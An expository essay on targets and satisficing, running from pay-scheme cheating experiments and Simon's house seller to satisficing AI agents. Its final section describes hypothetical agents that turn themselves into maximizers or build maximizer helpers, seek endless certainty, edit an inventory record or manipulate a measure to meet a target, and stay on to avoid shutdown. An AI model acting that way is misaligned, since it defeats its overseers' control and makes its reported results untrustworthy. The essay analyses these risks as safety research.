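Schweitzer and colleagues compared a goal with no goal, and nobody in their experiment earned more for each extra word. It therefore could not show whether a target causes more cheating than a reward for producing as much as possible. Cadsby, Song and Tapon (2010), in *Are You Paying Your Employees to Cheat?*, made that comparison with the same word game, 158 Canadian students and three ways of paying them:

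- A piece rate paid $0.40 for every word.
- Target pay was $3.60 for each round with at least nine words, and nothing for fewer.
- A tournament paid $3.60 for each round in which a student's score was at or above the 85th percentile of the session.

Another student marked each person's words. That person then got their workbook back and could overrule the marker before reporting their score and collecting their pay.

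Students produced about the same number of correct words under all three schemes. But those on target pay claimed more than two and a half times as many false words as those on either of the other schemes. They also made false claims in more rounds, and more of them cheated at least once. Counting only words where the student overruled a marker who had been right, those on target pay claimed an average of 4.1 false words each over the seven rounds. About a quarter of these did not affect anyone's pay, for example because they took a score from seven to eight. Some false claims may have been honest mistakes, but carelessness is unlikely to explain such a large difference between schemes.

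Each scheme had only one session, with 50 to 56 students, so something peculiar to one session could have affected the result. The tournament also differed from target pay in more than its formula, because students in the tournament did not know how many words they needed to win, and those who cheated took money from other students instead of from the researchers.

Bonuses can also encourage cheating when they aren't tied to a target. In an online experiment, Gill, Prowse and Vlassopoulos (2012, *Cheating in the workplace*) found that people cheated more when their pay included random bonuses, although their productivity did not change.

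### Jensen's case for linear pay

The economist Michael Jensen proposed removing targets from pay. In *Paying People to Lie* (2003), he argued that firms should pay in direct proportion to results, with no jumps in pay at particular levels of performance.

Suppose a salesperson earns a $1,000 bonus for reaching 100 sales in a year and has 97 in late December. Persuading three January customers to sign early earns the whole bonus, even if the firm has to offer them a discount. At a flat $10 per sale, moving those sales forward adds $30 to this year's pay and takes $30 from next year's. Such linear pay also removes a reason to lie when the firm sets its budget, because a manager whose pay does not depend on the target gains nothing by pretending that only a low target is realistic.

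But the salesperson can still invent sales. Each invented sale earns $10 under linear pay, while under the quota someone with 97 sales has no reason to invent more than three.

Cadsby and colleagues show with a simple model that either a piece rate or target pay can produce more lying, depending on how guilt grows with the size of the lie. Two hypothetical students, paid at the rates used in the researchers' experiment, illustrate this. The first feels guilt worth 50 cents for each false word, so this student is honest on a piece rate of 40 cents a word. On target pay, the same student with eight words will add a false ninth, because it brings in $3.60. The second student feels guilt worth a dollar for lying at all, plus 10 cents for each false word. This student also adds one word on target pay. On the piece rate, three false words earn $1.20 but bring guilt worth $1.30, while four earn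 $1.60 and bring guilt worth $1.40. Each further word adds a net 30 cents, so the student keeps adding words until the claim stops being believable.

In the experiment, students lied less under the piece rate, which suggests that guilt rose steeply enough to restrain most of them. This supports Jensen, but the sums were small and the participants had a conscience. Someone who felt no guilt and feared no audit would claim an unlimited number of words under a piece rate, but only enough to reach the target under target pay.

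### Targets based on past results

An employer who doesn't know how much people can produce may use last year's output as this year's target. Bevan and Hood describe the resulting ratchet effect, in which good results lead to a harder target and so give people a reason to hold back. Soviet factory directors commonly held back for this reason. The economist Alec Nove wrote in 1958 that a wise director would exceed the plan by 5 percent but never by 25.

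Suppose a factory director earns a bonus each year the factory meets its plan, and each year's plan equals the previous year's output. This year's plan is 100 tonnes, and the factory could make 125. Next year a shortage of materials will limit it to 110. If the director makes 125 tonnes this year, he or she will earn this year's bonus but miss next year's plan of 125. Making 105 tonnes instead will earn both bonuses, and the planners will never find out that the factory could have made 125.

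This is gaming even though every figure is true. The director manipulates the target through the proxy. A thermostat cannot do this because its setpoint does not depend on its past readings. Bevan and Hood cite a study that found ratchet effects in NHS cost targets in the 1990s.

A fixed target that is the same for everyone removes the ratchet effect, but it gives the best performers no reason to stay above the target. Bevan and Hood point out that remedies for one of these problems tend to make the other worse. Linear pay is also subject to the ratchet effect unless the employer can promise not to change the rate. If a firm cuts its piece rate whenever workers earn a lot, they will learn to work more slowly.

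### Tasks that nobody measures

A doctor who hurries to meet a waiting-time target has less time for careful examination, which is harder to measure. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, an employee divides effort between tasks and would do some of each even without a bonus. The employer can pay only for what it measures.

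Take the simplest case, with one measured task, one unmeasured task and an employee who does not mind risk. Let B₁ be the value to the employer of an extra unit of effort on the measured task, and B₂ the value of an extra unit on the unmeasured one. Let s be the amount of effort that the employee withdraws from the unmeasured task for each unit added to the measured one. The best reward per unit of measured effort is

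α = B₁ − s · B₂

If the tasks do not compete, s is 0 and the employer should pay the full value B₁. Suppose speed is worth 10 and careful examination 8. If each extra hour spent on speed takes half an hour from examination, the best reward is 10 − 0.5 · 8 = 6. If it takes a whole hour, the best reward is 2. If it takes a whole hour and examination is worth 10 or more, the employer should not reward speed at all, even with a perfect measure of it. When the measure is noisy and employees dislike risk, the best reward is smaller.

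An English hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. Bevan and Hood report that 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result, and that the true number was probably higher.

Removing the jump from the payoff does not solve this problem, since Holmström and Milgrom derived their result for linear pay. A target can even have an advantage, because once a department has met it, staff gain nothing more by taking time from other work, whereas linear pay always rewards them for doing so. But this advantage exists only if the target is within reach, and A&E departments in England have collectively missed the 95 percent standard every year since 2013–14.

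## Simon's house seller: stopping at an acceptable offer

Someone selling a house chooses the lowest price they will accept, unlike a salesperson, whose employer sets the quota. The American economist Herbert Simon used the house seller as an example in 1955 to introduce the idea of satisficing.

In the economic theory of the time, a rational person knows all the available options, can put a value on every outcome and calculates which option is best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon saw no evidence that people make, or could make, such calculations in complex situations. His house seller only sorts prices into two classes. If the aspiration level is $15,000, any offer at or above it is satisfactory and any lower offer is not.

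The seller takes the first satisfactory offer. An obvious objection is that $25,000 is better than $16,000, although both are satisfactory. Simon replied that the seller may never get to compare the two, because offers can arrive one at a time and the seller may have to accept or reject each one before seeing the next.

The aspiration level rises when satisfactory options prove easy to find and falls when they prove hard to find, so the seller is likely to find an acceptable offer eventually. A more persistent seller may look for more buyers before lowering the price. People can also set several levels at once, such as one for a job's salary and one for its climate, without deciding how much salary would make up for bad weather.

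Simon proposed the model because people have limited information and limited ability to calculate. He estimated that the next sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game could be played in about 10²⁴ ways. By looking only for a clearly good move, he cut this to fewer than 100 lines of play in each of two test positions.

Protection from bad measures was not one of these reasons. The seller wants a high price and sees the price directly, so the proxy and the true value are the same. But the rule does give some protection if some buyers overstate what they can pay, because the average exaggeration in the accepted offer does not rise with the number of buyers. It would rise if the seller took the highest offer.

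### Five offers and a price of 290,000

Suppose each offer is equally likely to fall anywhere between 200,000 and 300,000, and the seller's aspiration level is 280,000. One offer in five is acceptable, so the seller sees five offers on average. The accepted offer lies between 280,000 and 300,000, so the average sale price is 290,000.

Now consider a maximizer who knows this distribution and pays 2,000 for each offer, in advertising and time. Let R be the lowest price that this seller should accept. At R, the expected gain from seeing one more offer must equal its cost:

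E[max(offer − R, 0)] = 2,000

The chance that the next offer beats R is (300,000 − R) / 100,000, and an offer that beats it does so by (300,000 − R) / 2 on average. Multiplying these gives

(300,000 − R)² / 200,000 = 2,000, so R = 280,000

The maximizer and the satisficer therefore follow exactly the same rule. Other levels leave the seller with less:

| Lowest price accepted | Average number of offers | Average sale price | Left after search costs |
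|---|---|---|---|
| 260,000 | 2.5 | 280,000 | 275,000 |
| 270,000 | 3.3 | 285,000 | 278,333 |
| 280,000 | 5 | 290,000 | 280,000 |
| 290,000 | 10 | 295,000 | 275,000 |

### Is satisficing just maximizing with search costs?

This result suggests that satisficing is just maximizing with the cost of searching included. The same formula gives a cost that would justify any other acceptance level in the range, such as 8,000 per offer for a level of 260,000 or 500 for a level of 290,000. An observer who knows only the seller's level therefore can't tell whether the seller is satisficing or maximizing with a search cost.

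The sellers behave differently when conditions change. If the cost of an offer doubles to 4,000, the maximizer immediately lowers the acceptance level to about 271,700, while the satisficer has no rule for responding to the cost. If every offer falls by 30,000, a maximizer who knows this lowers the level to 250,000. A satisficer who keeps the level at 280,000 never sells, and one who adapts lowers it only after a run of disappointing offers.

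Simon accepted that if people could measure search costs and payoffs in the same units, one could calculate how persistent they should be. But his central point was that people generally do not know these costs.

Simon's appendix shows how much a maximizer has to know. It leaves out search costs and gives the seller a deadline. On the last day, the seller accepts any offer. On each earlier day, the best minimum price to accept is the price the seller can expect after refusing that day's offers. If one offer arrives each day, between 200,000 and 300,000, the last day's offer is worth 250,000 on average, so the seller should accept at least 250,000 the day before. The minimum is 262,500 one day earlier and about 269,500 the day before that. To calculate each minimum, the seller must know the distribution of offers on every later day. A seller who lacks this information can start with a high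 price, watch what buyers offer and adjust the price until a buyer meets it.

The search-cost formula therefore shows when an acceptance level is optimal, but not how a seller who doesn't know the distribution of offers or the search cost arrives at one. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) draw a similar distinction in *Satisficing*, a review of more than 60 years of research. When people know all the options, outcomes and probabilities, satisficing usually does worse than optimizing. It can do better when they cannot list the possible outcomes, or when the best option is too hard to compute.

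### Beating an uncertain target

Targets and maximizing are also linked through expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty. It gives each outcome a number called its utility and recommends the option with the highest average utility. In *Expected Utility Without Utility*, Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1996) showed that this average can also be read as the probability of beating a random benchmark. In *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, Bordley and LiCalzi (2000) extended the result to decisions in which the probabilities are a person's own judgements.

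Let T be an uncertain target, and let the utility u of a price x be the probability that x meets the target:

u(x) = P(T ≤ x)

If an option leads to an uncertain price Y that is independent of T, then

Σ u(x) · P(Y = x) = P(Y ≥ T)

The left side is the option's expected utility and the right side is its chance of meeting the target. The translation also works in reverse, because a utility scaled to run from 0 to 1 has the same form as a cumulative probability.

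Suppose the seller wants enough money for their next house, which will cost 220,000 with probability 0.5, 260,000 with probability 0.3 and 300,000 with probability 0.2. A firm offer of 260,000 is enough 80 percent of the time. A deal that pays either 220,000 or 300,000, with equal odds, has the same average price but is enough only 75 percent of the time, so the seller takes the firm offer. An economist would call this seller risk-averse. In terms of targets, the seller prefers the firm offer because low targets are more likely than high ones.

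Given this equivalence, describing a goal as a target need not change behaviour. If the next house is equally likely to cost anything from 200,000 to 300,000, each extra 1,000 adds one percentage point to the chance of affording it. Within that range the seller ranks options by their average price, just as a maximizer of price would. Uncertainty about the target has removed the point at which the seller stops benefiting from a higher price and so has no more reason to inflate it.

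Simon's seller stops at the first acceptable offer, while Bordley and LiCalzi's decision-maker compares all the options and picks the one most likely to meet the target. The equivalence does not address when to stop looking, so it does not show that Simon's seller is a maximizer.

The equivalence also requires the target to be independent of the options. In Bordley and LiCalzi's example, two investments can earn the same return, one when inflation is high and the other when it is low. The same return buys less when inflation is high, so it is less likely to meet the investor's target. Independence can also fail when aspirations adapt, since a person who receives a poor offer may lower their target. *Benchmarking real-valued acts* (Castagnoli and LiCalzi, 2006) treats expected utility as the special case in which the benchmark and the options are independent. When outcomes have several attributes,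 such as a job's salary and location, *On Equivalent Target-Oriented Formulations for Multiattribute Utility* shows that a utility function can't always be rewritten as a target.

### How people search in experiments

In *Search and Satisficing*, Caplin, Dean and Martin tested whether people stop at "good enough" by asking students at New York University to choose among sums of money. Each option was an arithmetic problem written out in words, with three or seven additions and subtractions, so finding its value took effort. The students knew how the values were distributed.

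In one experiment, 76 students had up to two minutes per round and could change their selection at any time. The computer recorded the selection at a random moment, and that was the one that could earn them money. They therefore had a reason to keep the best option found so far selected, which let the researchers see the values at which they went on searching and the values at which they stopped. The estimated stopping levels were:

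| Number of options | Stopping level, simple sums | Missed the best option | Stopping level, complex sums | Missed the best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $9.54 | 11% | $6.36 | 47% |
| 20 | $11.18 | 26% | $9.95 | 59% |
| 40 | $15.54 | 38% | $10.84 | 81% |

A fixed stopping level correctly described about 86 percent of decisions to stop or continue with simple sums and 78 percent with complex ones. Random stopping would have matched 50 percent. Caplin and colleagues also tested a model in which students examined every option but made arithmetic errors. It predicted fewer and smaller losses than the students had.

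The results only partly support the search-cost explanation. Students set lower levels for complex sums, as they should if harder sums take more effort. But they also set higher levels when there were more options, although the optimal level does not depend on the number of options. They should also have lowered their levels during each round, because later selections were less likely to count, but Caplin and colleagues found no evidence that they did. The researchers suggest that the students may have been using a rule of thumb from everyday life, where looking at more options also teaches people what is available.

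Other evidence supports the same conclusion. Salant and Spenkuch (2022), in *Complexity and Satisficing*, analysed hundreds of millions of moves by experienced chess players and found that a satisficing model predicted them better than maximization did. Standard job-search models imply that a job seeker's minimum acceptable wage stays constant, but Brown, Flinn and Schotter (2011), in *Real-Time Search in the Laboratory and the Market*, note strong evidence that it falls as the search goes on. Adaptive aspirations would explain this, but so would dwindling savings.

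### When the level is too high

Computer scientists study satisficing in problems where a learner chooses repeatedly and finds out how good each option is only by trying it. They call these bandit problems, after slot machines, and call each option an arm. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, analyse a rule called risk-sensitive satisficing, which gives each arm the value

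I = ρ · (r − S)

where ρ is the arm's share of all trials so far, r is its average payoff and S is the aspiration level. The learner picks the arm with the highest value.

Suppose arm A has had 80 of 100 trials, with an average reward of 0.7, and arm B has had the other 20, with an average reward of 0.5. With an aspiration level of 0.6, A's value is 0.8 · 0.1 = 0.08 and B's is 0.2 · (−0.1) = −0.02, so the learner stays with A. With a level of 1.0, A's value is −0.24 and B's is −0.10, so the learner switches to B. When no arm's average reaches the aspiration level, the rule favours arms the learner has rarely tried.

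If the level lies between the true averages of the best and second-best arms, only the best arm is acceptable, so satisficing and maximizing lead to the same choice. The learner's total loss, compared with always choosing the best arm, then stays bounded however long the learner continues.

If the level is unattainable, the learner never settles on one arm. In the example with a level of 1.0, the trials approach a split at which both arms have the same value. If the averages stay at 0.7 and 0.5, A gets five-eighths of the trials and B three-eighths, so the learner keeps using the worse arm indefinitely. Shinriki and colleagues simulated problems with eight arms and a level of 1.0, and the loss grew linearly. This learner does worse than a maximizer, unlike a heater with an unreachable setpoint, which behaves like one.

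Their remedy is to lower the level towards the best average seen so far as evidence builds up that no other arm is better. This reduced the loss in the simulations, but the proof that the loss stays finite applies only to a fixed level.

A change in the environment causes a different problem. Zhang, Zhu and Xie (2026), in *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization*, measure only how far the chosen arm's true average falls below the level. If some arm exceeds the level and the averages stay the same, a good algorithm can keep the total shortfall below a fixed limit, however many rounds it plays. If the averages can change even once, at an unknown time, the total must in general grow with the logarithm of the number of rounds. The learner has to distinguish a real decline from a run of bad luck, and long runs of bad luck are more likely when there are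 more rounds. This growth is slow, since going from a thousand rounds to a million only doubles the logarithm.

### Buyers who know the level

In Simon's model, offers do not depend on the seller's rule, but real buyers may learn the rule and adjust their bids. If buyers discover that the seller will accept 280,000, those willing to pay 300,000 will bid 280,000 or just above. The average sale price then falls from 290,000 to about 280,000, and offers cluster at the threshold, as hospital departures clustered just before four hours.

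A maximizer who recalculates can lose even more. Suppose everyone willing to pay the seller's minimum bids exactly that amount, while other buyers still bid as much as they are willing to pay. Waiting for a better offer is now less worthwhile, so a seller who pays 2,000 per offer should lower the minimum to about 271,700. Each time buyers learn the new minimum and bid down to it, the best minimum falls again, to about 265,400, then 260,000, and so on. A satisficer who refuses to go below 280,000 avoids this decline but may not sell if the market really has weakened.

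A satisficer whose level adapts is vulnerable to false information. Suppose that after each rejected offer, the seller moves the level a quarter of the way towards that offer. A buyer could ask three friends to bid 200,000 each. The level would fall from 280,000 to 260,000, then to 245,000 and then to 233,750. The buyer could then offer 233,750, and the seller would accept. The Soviet factory director who held back output to keep next year's plan low influenced a target in the same way. A firm minimum price limits the damage, but buyers who learn that minimum can aim for it.

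Buyers can also make offers they don't intend to honour. Someone who can pay only 250,000 might promise 280,000 to end the search and ask for a discount later. If the seller instead waited for ten honest offers, the best would average about 291,000, so the buyer would usually have to exaggerate more to win.

Whoever controls the order of the offers can affect the outcome without lying. If an estate agent has offers of 281,000 and 299,000 and presents the lower one first, the seller takes it. In Caplin and colleagues' experiment, about half the students tended to search the screen from top to bottom, and these students were less likely to find the best option when it was further down.

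## An AI agent told to reach a range of outcomes

Simon's house seller could only accept or refuse buyers' offers. An AI agent that makes its own plans has far more options, and some could meet a modest target while doing great harm. Several writers on AI risk have argued that satisficing therefore gives little protection, though their arguments apply to different versions of it.

### Turning into a maximizer, or building one

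In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong (2011) considers an agent that is content with any plan whose expected utility reaches a threshold. Utility here can be as simple as the number of paperclips the agent makes. The argument has three steps:

1. A maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, so putting a maximizer in charge yields at least as much expected utility as leaving a satisficer in charge.
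2. If a satisficer has a plan that reaches its threshold, it can therefore also reach the threshold by turning itself into a maximizer and letting the maximizer carry out the plan.
3. For an agent that can rewrite its own code, this may be easier than carrying out a complicated plan itself.

The word "want" in the title is too strong, because the rule does not favour one acceptable plan over another. Suppose an agent needs one paperclip and can make it by pressing a button. Pressing the button meets the threshold, but so does covering a continent with factories before pressing it. The rule treats the two plans as equally good, so the outcome depends on which one the agent's search finds first.

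A commenter on Armstrong's article describes a game show in which a satisficer does have a reason to become a maximizer. Sally is a satisficer whose threshold is an expected nine paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine and, if she refuses those, ten. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so before the toss she expects (8 + 9) / 2 = 8.5, which is below her threshold. If she first turns herself into a maximizer, she will hold out for ten and expect (8 + 10) / 2 = 9, which meets her threshold.

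This example depends on Sally choosing one move at a time. If she could commit to a whole strategy before the toss, she would plan to refuse the nine. She would then play this game as a maximizer would, without having to rewrite herself. In games where several strategies reached her threshold, she could still choose among them in some way other than maximizing.

Another commenter thinks the greater danger is that a satisficer will build a maximizer as a helper, much as the lazy paperclip AI could run a copy of itself without the laziness. The helper may keep gathering resources after the satisficer has stopped.

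A threshold on expected utility also permits absurd gambles. A chance of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips has an expected value of ten, so it satisfies an agent with a threshold of nine, although the agent will almost certainly end up with nothing. One remedy is to cap the utility of each outcome, so that nine paperclips or more always count as nine. The gamble is then almost worthless, and a tenth paperclip adds no utility. But Armstrong points out that such an agent is a maximizer with a bounded utility function.

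### Certainty-seeking

Bounded utility gives an agent a reason to keep acting after it appears to have reached its goal, a problem the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to the book, gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once the agent appears to have made them, it always gains more by becoming more certain that there are ten than by stopping.

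The argument assumes that the agent maximizes only the probability of success. Its sensors and memory could be wrong, so this probability never reaches 1. Suppose the agent is 99.9 percent sure that it has made ten paperclips, and each recount removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt. The first recount raises the probability by 0.0009, the second by 0.00009 and the third by 0.000009. These gains shrink but never reach zero, and the goal doesn't penalize recounting, so the agent never has a reason to stop. Even if recounting stopped helping, it could build better sensors, or a larger computer to look for mistakes in its reasoning.

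A small penalty for each recount would stop it. If the penalty is 0.0005 on the same scale, only the first recount is worth making. However, the penalty has to cover everything that people would mind losing. If the designers penalize the use of electricity but not land, the agent may choose ways of checking that use a lot of land.

Widening the target to a range does not help if the agent maximizes the probability of being in that range, because it still has a reason to keep checking. A summary of Bostrom's argument published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) gives the example of a goal of between 800,000 and 1.5 million paperclips. The summary also includes an agent that may stop once it is 95 percent sure of success. This agent does not need to check endlessly, but Bostrom replies that it might reach 95 percent in a way that people would not find sensible.

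The objections therefore apply to three versions of satisficing as follows:

| The agent's instruction | Might it accept a destructive plan? | Does it seek ever more certainty? |
|---|---|---|
| Find a plan with an expected total of at least ten | Yes, including building a maximizer | No |
| Maximize the probability that the total is ten | Yes, if the plan raises the probability | Yes |
| Find a plan that is at least 95 percent likely to give ten | Yes, if the plan reaches 95 percent | No, it can stop at 95 percent |

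An agent seeks certainty because it is told to maximize a probability, so designers can avoid this by setting a probability that counts as high enough. But in every row the agent can still choose a destructive plan, because none of these instructions restricts the means.

### Aiming at an expected total

SatisfIA, a research project led by the mathematician Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, designs agents that have to bring a measured quantity to a stated value or into a stated range, and that do not treat a higher score as better. The agents can meet such a target in many ways, and the project tries to make them safer by letting designers add criteria for choosing among those ways.

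The project's 2024 article *Aspiration based designs 2 formal framework basic algorithm* describes the simplest version. The agent has a world model that predicts the probability of each result of each action. A task lasts for a limited number of steps, and each step changes the measured quantity. The sum of these changes is called the total, and the agent must make its expected value equal to an aspiration E.

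Suppose that one available action leads to an expected total of 2 and another to an expected total of 10, and that the aspiration is 5. The agent picks between them at random, taking the higher action with probability

p = (5 − 2) / (10 − 2) = 3/8

and the lower one with probability 5/8. The expected total is then 5/8 · 2 + 3/8 · 10 = 5. An agent told to reach at least 5 could simply take the action worth 10.

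Most tasks have more than one step, so the agent also has to account for what it can still achieve later. Before it starts, it uses the world model to calculate a feasibility interval for each situation and each action, which runs from the lowest to the highest expected total it could reach from there. If the aspiration lies outside the interval for the starting situation, no policy can meet it, and the agent can report this at once. A heater set to an unreachable 60 degrees runs at full power because it has no such check.

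In the article's main example, a household robot has to fetch apples. It can walk to the market, which always gets it there before closing time, take public transport, which does so with probability 2/3, or stay at home. At the market it buys either three apples or six. The feasibility intervals are 3 to 6 apples for walking, 2 to 4 for public transport and exactly 0 for staying at home.

If the aspiration is 2.5 apples, the robot assigns each action its own aspiration, the value in that action's interval closest to 2.5. These values are 3 for walking, 2.5 for public transport and 0 for staying at home. The robot then picks one action at or below 2.5 and one at or above it, and mixes them as before. If it picks staying at home and walking, it walks with probability 5/6, and if it walks, it buys three apples.

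If the robot picks public transport, it doesn't need to mix in another action, because public transport alone can meet the aspiration. But it must still carry the aspiration over to the next situation. An aspiration of 2.5 is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4, so at the market the new aspiration is a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, which is 3.75. The robot therefore buys three apples with probability 3/4 and six with probability 1/4. If it misses the market, it gets none. The expected total is 2/3 · 3.75 = 2.5, as required.

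The article proves that this works for every task in which the starting aspiration is feasible and the world model predicts correctly. The proof works backwards from the last step. Mixing two actions gives the right average in each situation, and moving the aspiration to the same relative position in the next interval keeps the average unchanged.

### Meeting an average by going to extremes

An agent can meet a target for its expected total and still cause terrible outcomes. It could toss a weighted coin at the start, then either maximize or minimize the total for the whole task. With the right weights, the expected total would exactly equal the aspiration. In the article's example, an agent asked to restore the pre-industrial climate could meet its target for the expected global temperature by choosing at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect.

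The algorithm discourages this by keeping each action's aspiration as close as possible to the current one. But if the agent takes an action whose interval does not contain the current aspiration, the new aspiration is at one end of that interval. From then on the agent behaves exactly like a maximizer or a minimizer. For example, the robot that walked to the market with an aspiration of 3 had to buy as few apples as it could.

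Moving the aspiration to the same relative position in every action's interval would avoid these ends but make the results more erratic. Suppose the agent can buy one apple or none on each of two days and wants one in total. Under the rule that keeps aspirations close, it always ends up with one. Under the alternative, it tosses a coin each day, so it ends up with none a quarter of the time and two a quarter of the time.

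An agent does not seek certainty if its aspiration is for an average outcome. Suppose such an agent aims for ten paperclips, is 99 percent sure it has made ten, and thinks there is a 1 percent chance it has made nine. Its expected total is 9.99. It can raise this to ten by making one more paperclip with probability 1 percent, and a recount would not bring it closer on average. If its aspiration were instead a range of 9.9 to 10.1, it could stop immediately.

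However, an agent could still meet its expected total by building a maximizer with a small, carefully chosen probability. Heitzig's team recognized that an agent might cause other agents to maximize, but left the problem out of the project's scope.

### Several measures at once

Most tasks involve more than one quantity. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extends the algorithm to any number of them. The aspiration becomes a set of acceptable combinations. This set must be convex, meaning that any average of two acceptable combinations is also acceptable. In one example, the agent must buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each.

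The agent can meet an aspiration for one measure by randomizing between two actions, but it generally needs three actions for two measures. Suppose its aspiration is an expected 5 apples and an expected cost of 4 euros. It can buy nothing, buy 10 apples for 6 euros at one shop, or buy 10 apples for 12 euros at another. If it takes these actions with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, the expected totals are 10/3 + 10/6 = 5 apples and 6/3 + 12/6 = 4 euros.

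With several measures, the combinations that the agent can still reach form a many-sided shape rather than an interval, and calculating it in full would take too long. Dima and colleagues replace it with a simpler shape inside it that has d + 1 corners for d measures, so it is a triangle for two. Each corner is the expected result of one reference policy. At each step, the agent picks one action freely and one in the direction of each corner. It then mixes these actions so that the result stays within the aspiration, giving the freely chosen action as much probability as possible.

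As before, the expected totals are guaranteed to be acceptable if the world model is correct and the aspiration overlaps with the simpler shape. Preparing for a task takes time proportional to the number of possible combinations of situation, action and next situation. In the simplest case, each later step takes time proportional to the number of actions and to the fourth power of the number of measures, so doubling the number of measures makes each step take about 16 times as long.

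Dima and colleagues could not prove how long the search for suitable reference policies takes, but in their numerical experiments the time seemed to grow in proportion to the number of measures. Their approach assumes that the agent can list the situations it might meet. They suggest that reinforcement learning could estimate the necessary quantities in more complex environments, and report encouraging preliminary results for a single measure.

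### Using the remaining freedom for safety

Many policies can meet an aspiration, whereas a maximizer usually has only one best policy or a few that are almost equivalent. Dima and colleagues propose several criteria for choosing among the policies that meet an aspiration. One is the KL divergence from a trusted default policy, such as one learned by watching people do similar tasks. Another, which they call disordering potential, measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it tried to, or if it malfunctioned. If there is no other source of chance, an agent that can steer the world along eight different paths has a disordering potential of ln 8, or about 2.08, and the potential is zero if only one path is possible.

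They advise against minimizing any of these criteria strictly, because that would bring back optimization of an imperfect measure. The agent instead chooses at random, with probabilities that fall as the combined penalty L rises:

P(action) ∝ exp(−β · L)

With β = 2, an action with no penalty is about seven times as likely to be chosen as one with a penalty of 1. The same caution applies to reducing the spread of the total. That would prevent the ice-age gamble, but an agent that minimized the spread would seek certainty.

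Simple criteria meant to discourage extreme actions can also lead to them. Heitzig's team considered an agent that has seven days to collect 14 apples and can pick or eat up to six each day. A rule that kept its aspirations near the middle of each feasibility interval led it to pick six apples on each of the first two days, two on the third and none after that. A rule against large daily changes led it to do nothing for four days, then pick two, six and six. Neither rule took the effects on later days into account.

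Heitzig has since worked on measures of power. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), written with Ram Potham, proposes an agent whose goal is to increase people's ability to pursue their own aims. As the title indicates, this agent does maximize a measure, although only softly, which again raises the question of what happens when the measure is wrong.

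### When the world model or the measure is wrong

The guarantee applies only to the world model's predictions. Suppose the apple-buying robot's model puts the chance of reaching the market by public transport at 2/3 when it is really 1/3. The model predicts an average of 2.5 apples, but the true average is 1/3 · 3.75 = 1.25. Unlike a thermostat, which would detect the shortfall and add heat, this algorithm has no way to detect that its probabilities are wrong.

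Repeating the task helps a little. In the article's example, the household eats 21 apples a week and likes to keep 5 in reserve, so with x apples left it asks for 21 + (5 − x). If a faulty model makes the robot bring back only half of what it aims for, the household soon has no apples left at the end of each week. It then asks for 26 and gets 13, whereas without the adjustment it would ask for 21 and get 10.5. The household's rule works like proportional control, so it reduces the shortfall but doesn't eliminate it.

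An error in the measure causes an equal error in the outcome, as it did for the thermostat with a lamp beside its sensor. If the robot can edit the household's inventory, it can meet the aspiration by typing in 21 apples instead of buying them. A safety criterion might even favour this, because editing one number changes the world less than a trip to the market does.

SatisfIA's project page presents aspirations as a way to reduce the risks of Goodhart's law. Its example is an AI system asked to keep global warming between zero and two degrees without reducing GDP. Such a system would have no reason to push warming or GDP to an extreme. It could still meet the GDP condition by influencing how statisticians calculate GDP, as Argentina's government did with inflation.

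### The retargetability theorem

Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli raise a more general doubt in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). Their theorem concerns how a decision rule responds when its goal changes, so the rule doesn't have to maximize anything.

Let A and B be two sets of outcomes. A rule is retargetable from A to B if, for every goal that leads it to favour A, swapping the values of some outcomes produces a goal that leads it to favour B. Suppose there are n such swaps, and they never turn two different goals into the same one. Each goal that leads the rule to favour A then has n counterparts that lead it to favour B. So among all the versions of any goal that result from rearranging its values, at least n times as many lead the rule to favour B as lead it to favour A.

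This matters for safety when B contains more outcomes than A. An agent that lets people shut it down might have only one possible outcome, while an agent that stays on can choose among many. Suppose there is one outcome with shutdown and three without it, and their values are 10, 6, 3 and 1 in some order. An agent that needs a value of at least 8 will accept only the outcome worth 10. That outcome is shutdown in 6 of the 24 possible orders, and the agent must stay on to reach it in the other 18.

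Lowering the threshold to 5 makes two outcomes acceptable. If the agent picks between them at random, it is certain to stay on in 12 assignments and equally likely to stay on or shut down in the other 12, so shutdown is never more likely than staying on. Turner and Tadepalli show that the theorem also covers maximizers, quantilizers (which choose at random from the best few percent of actions), and agents that usually but not always pick better options.

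Heitzig accepts that the theorem applies to satisficers and quantilizers, but not that it applies to SatisfIA's algorithms. To Heitzig, the counting argument seems to assume that the agent chooses uniformly at random from some set of policies. SatisfIA agents are meant to choose by explicit safety criteria, which could include having little power.

The theorem does not actually require a uniform random choice, since it covers maximizers too. But Heitzig's conclusion can still be correct, because a safety criterion that stays the same when the goal changes can stop the rule from being retargetable. Take the same four outcomes and an agent that must achieve an expected value of 5. Among the ways of doing so, it chooses the one that makes shutdown most likely:

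| Value of shutdown | Value of the outcome mixed with it | Probability of shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 4/9 |
| 6 | 1 | 4/5 |
| 3 | 10 | 5/7 |
| 1 | 10 | 5/9 |

Shutdown is now more likely than staying on in three of the four rows, which represent 18 of the 24 assignments. The fixed preference for shutdown reversed the tendency. The aspiration was necessary for this, because a maximizer would have had no freedom to act on the preference. It was not sufficient, because an agent choosing at random would not have favoured shutdown.

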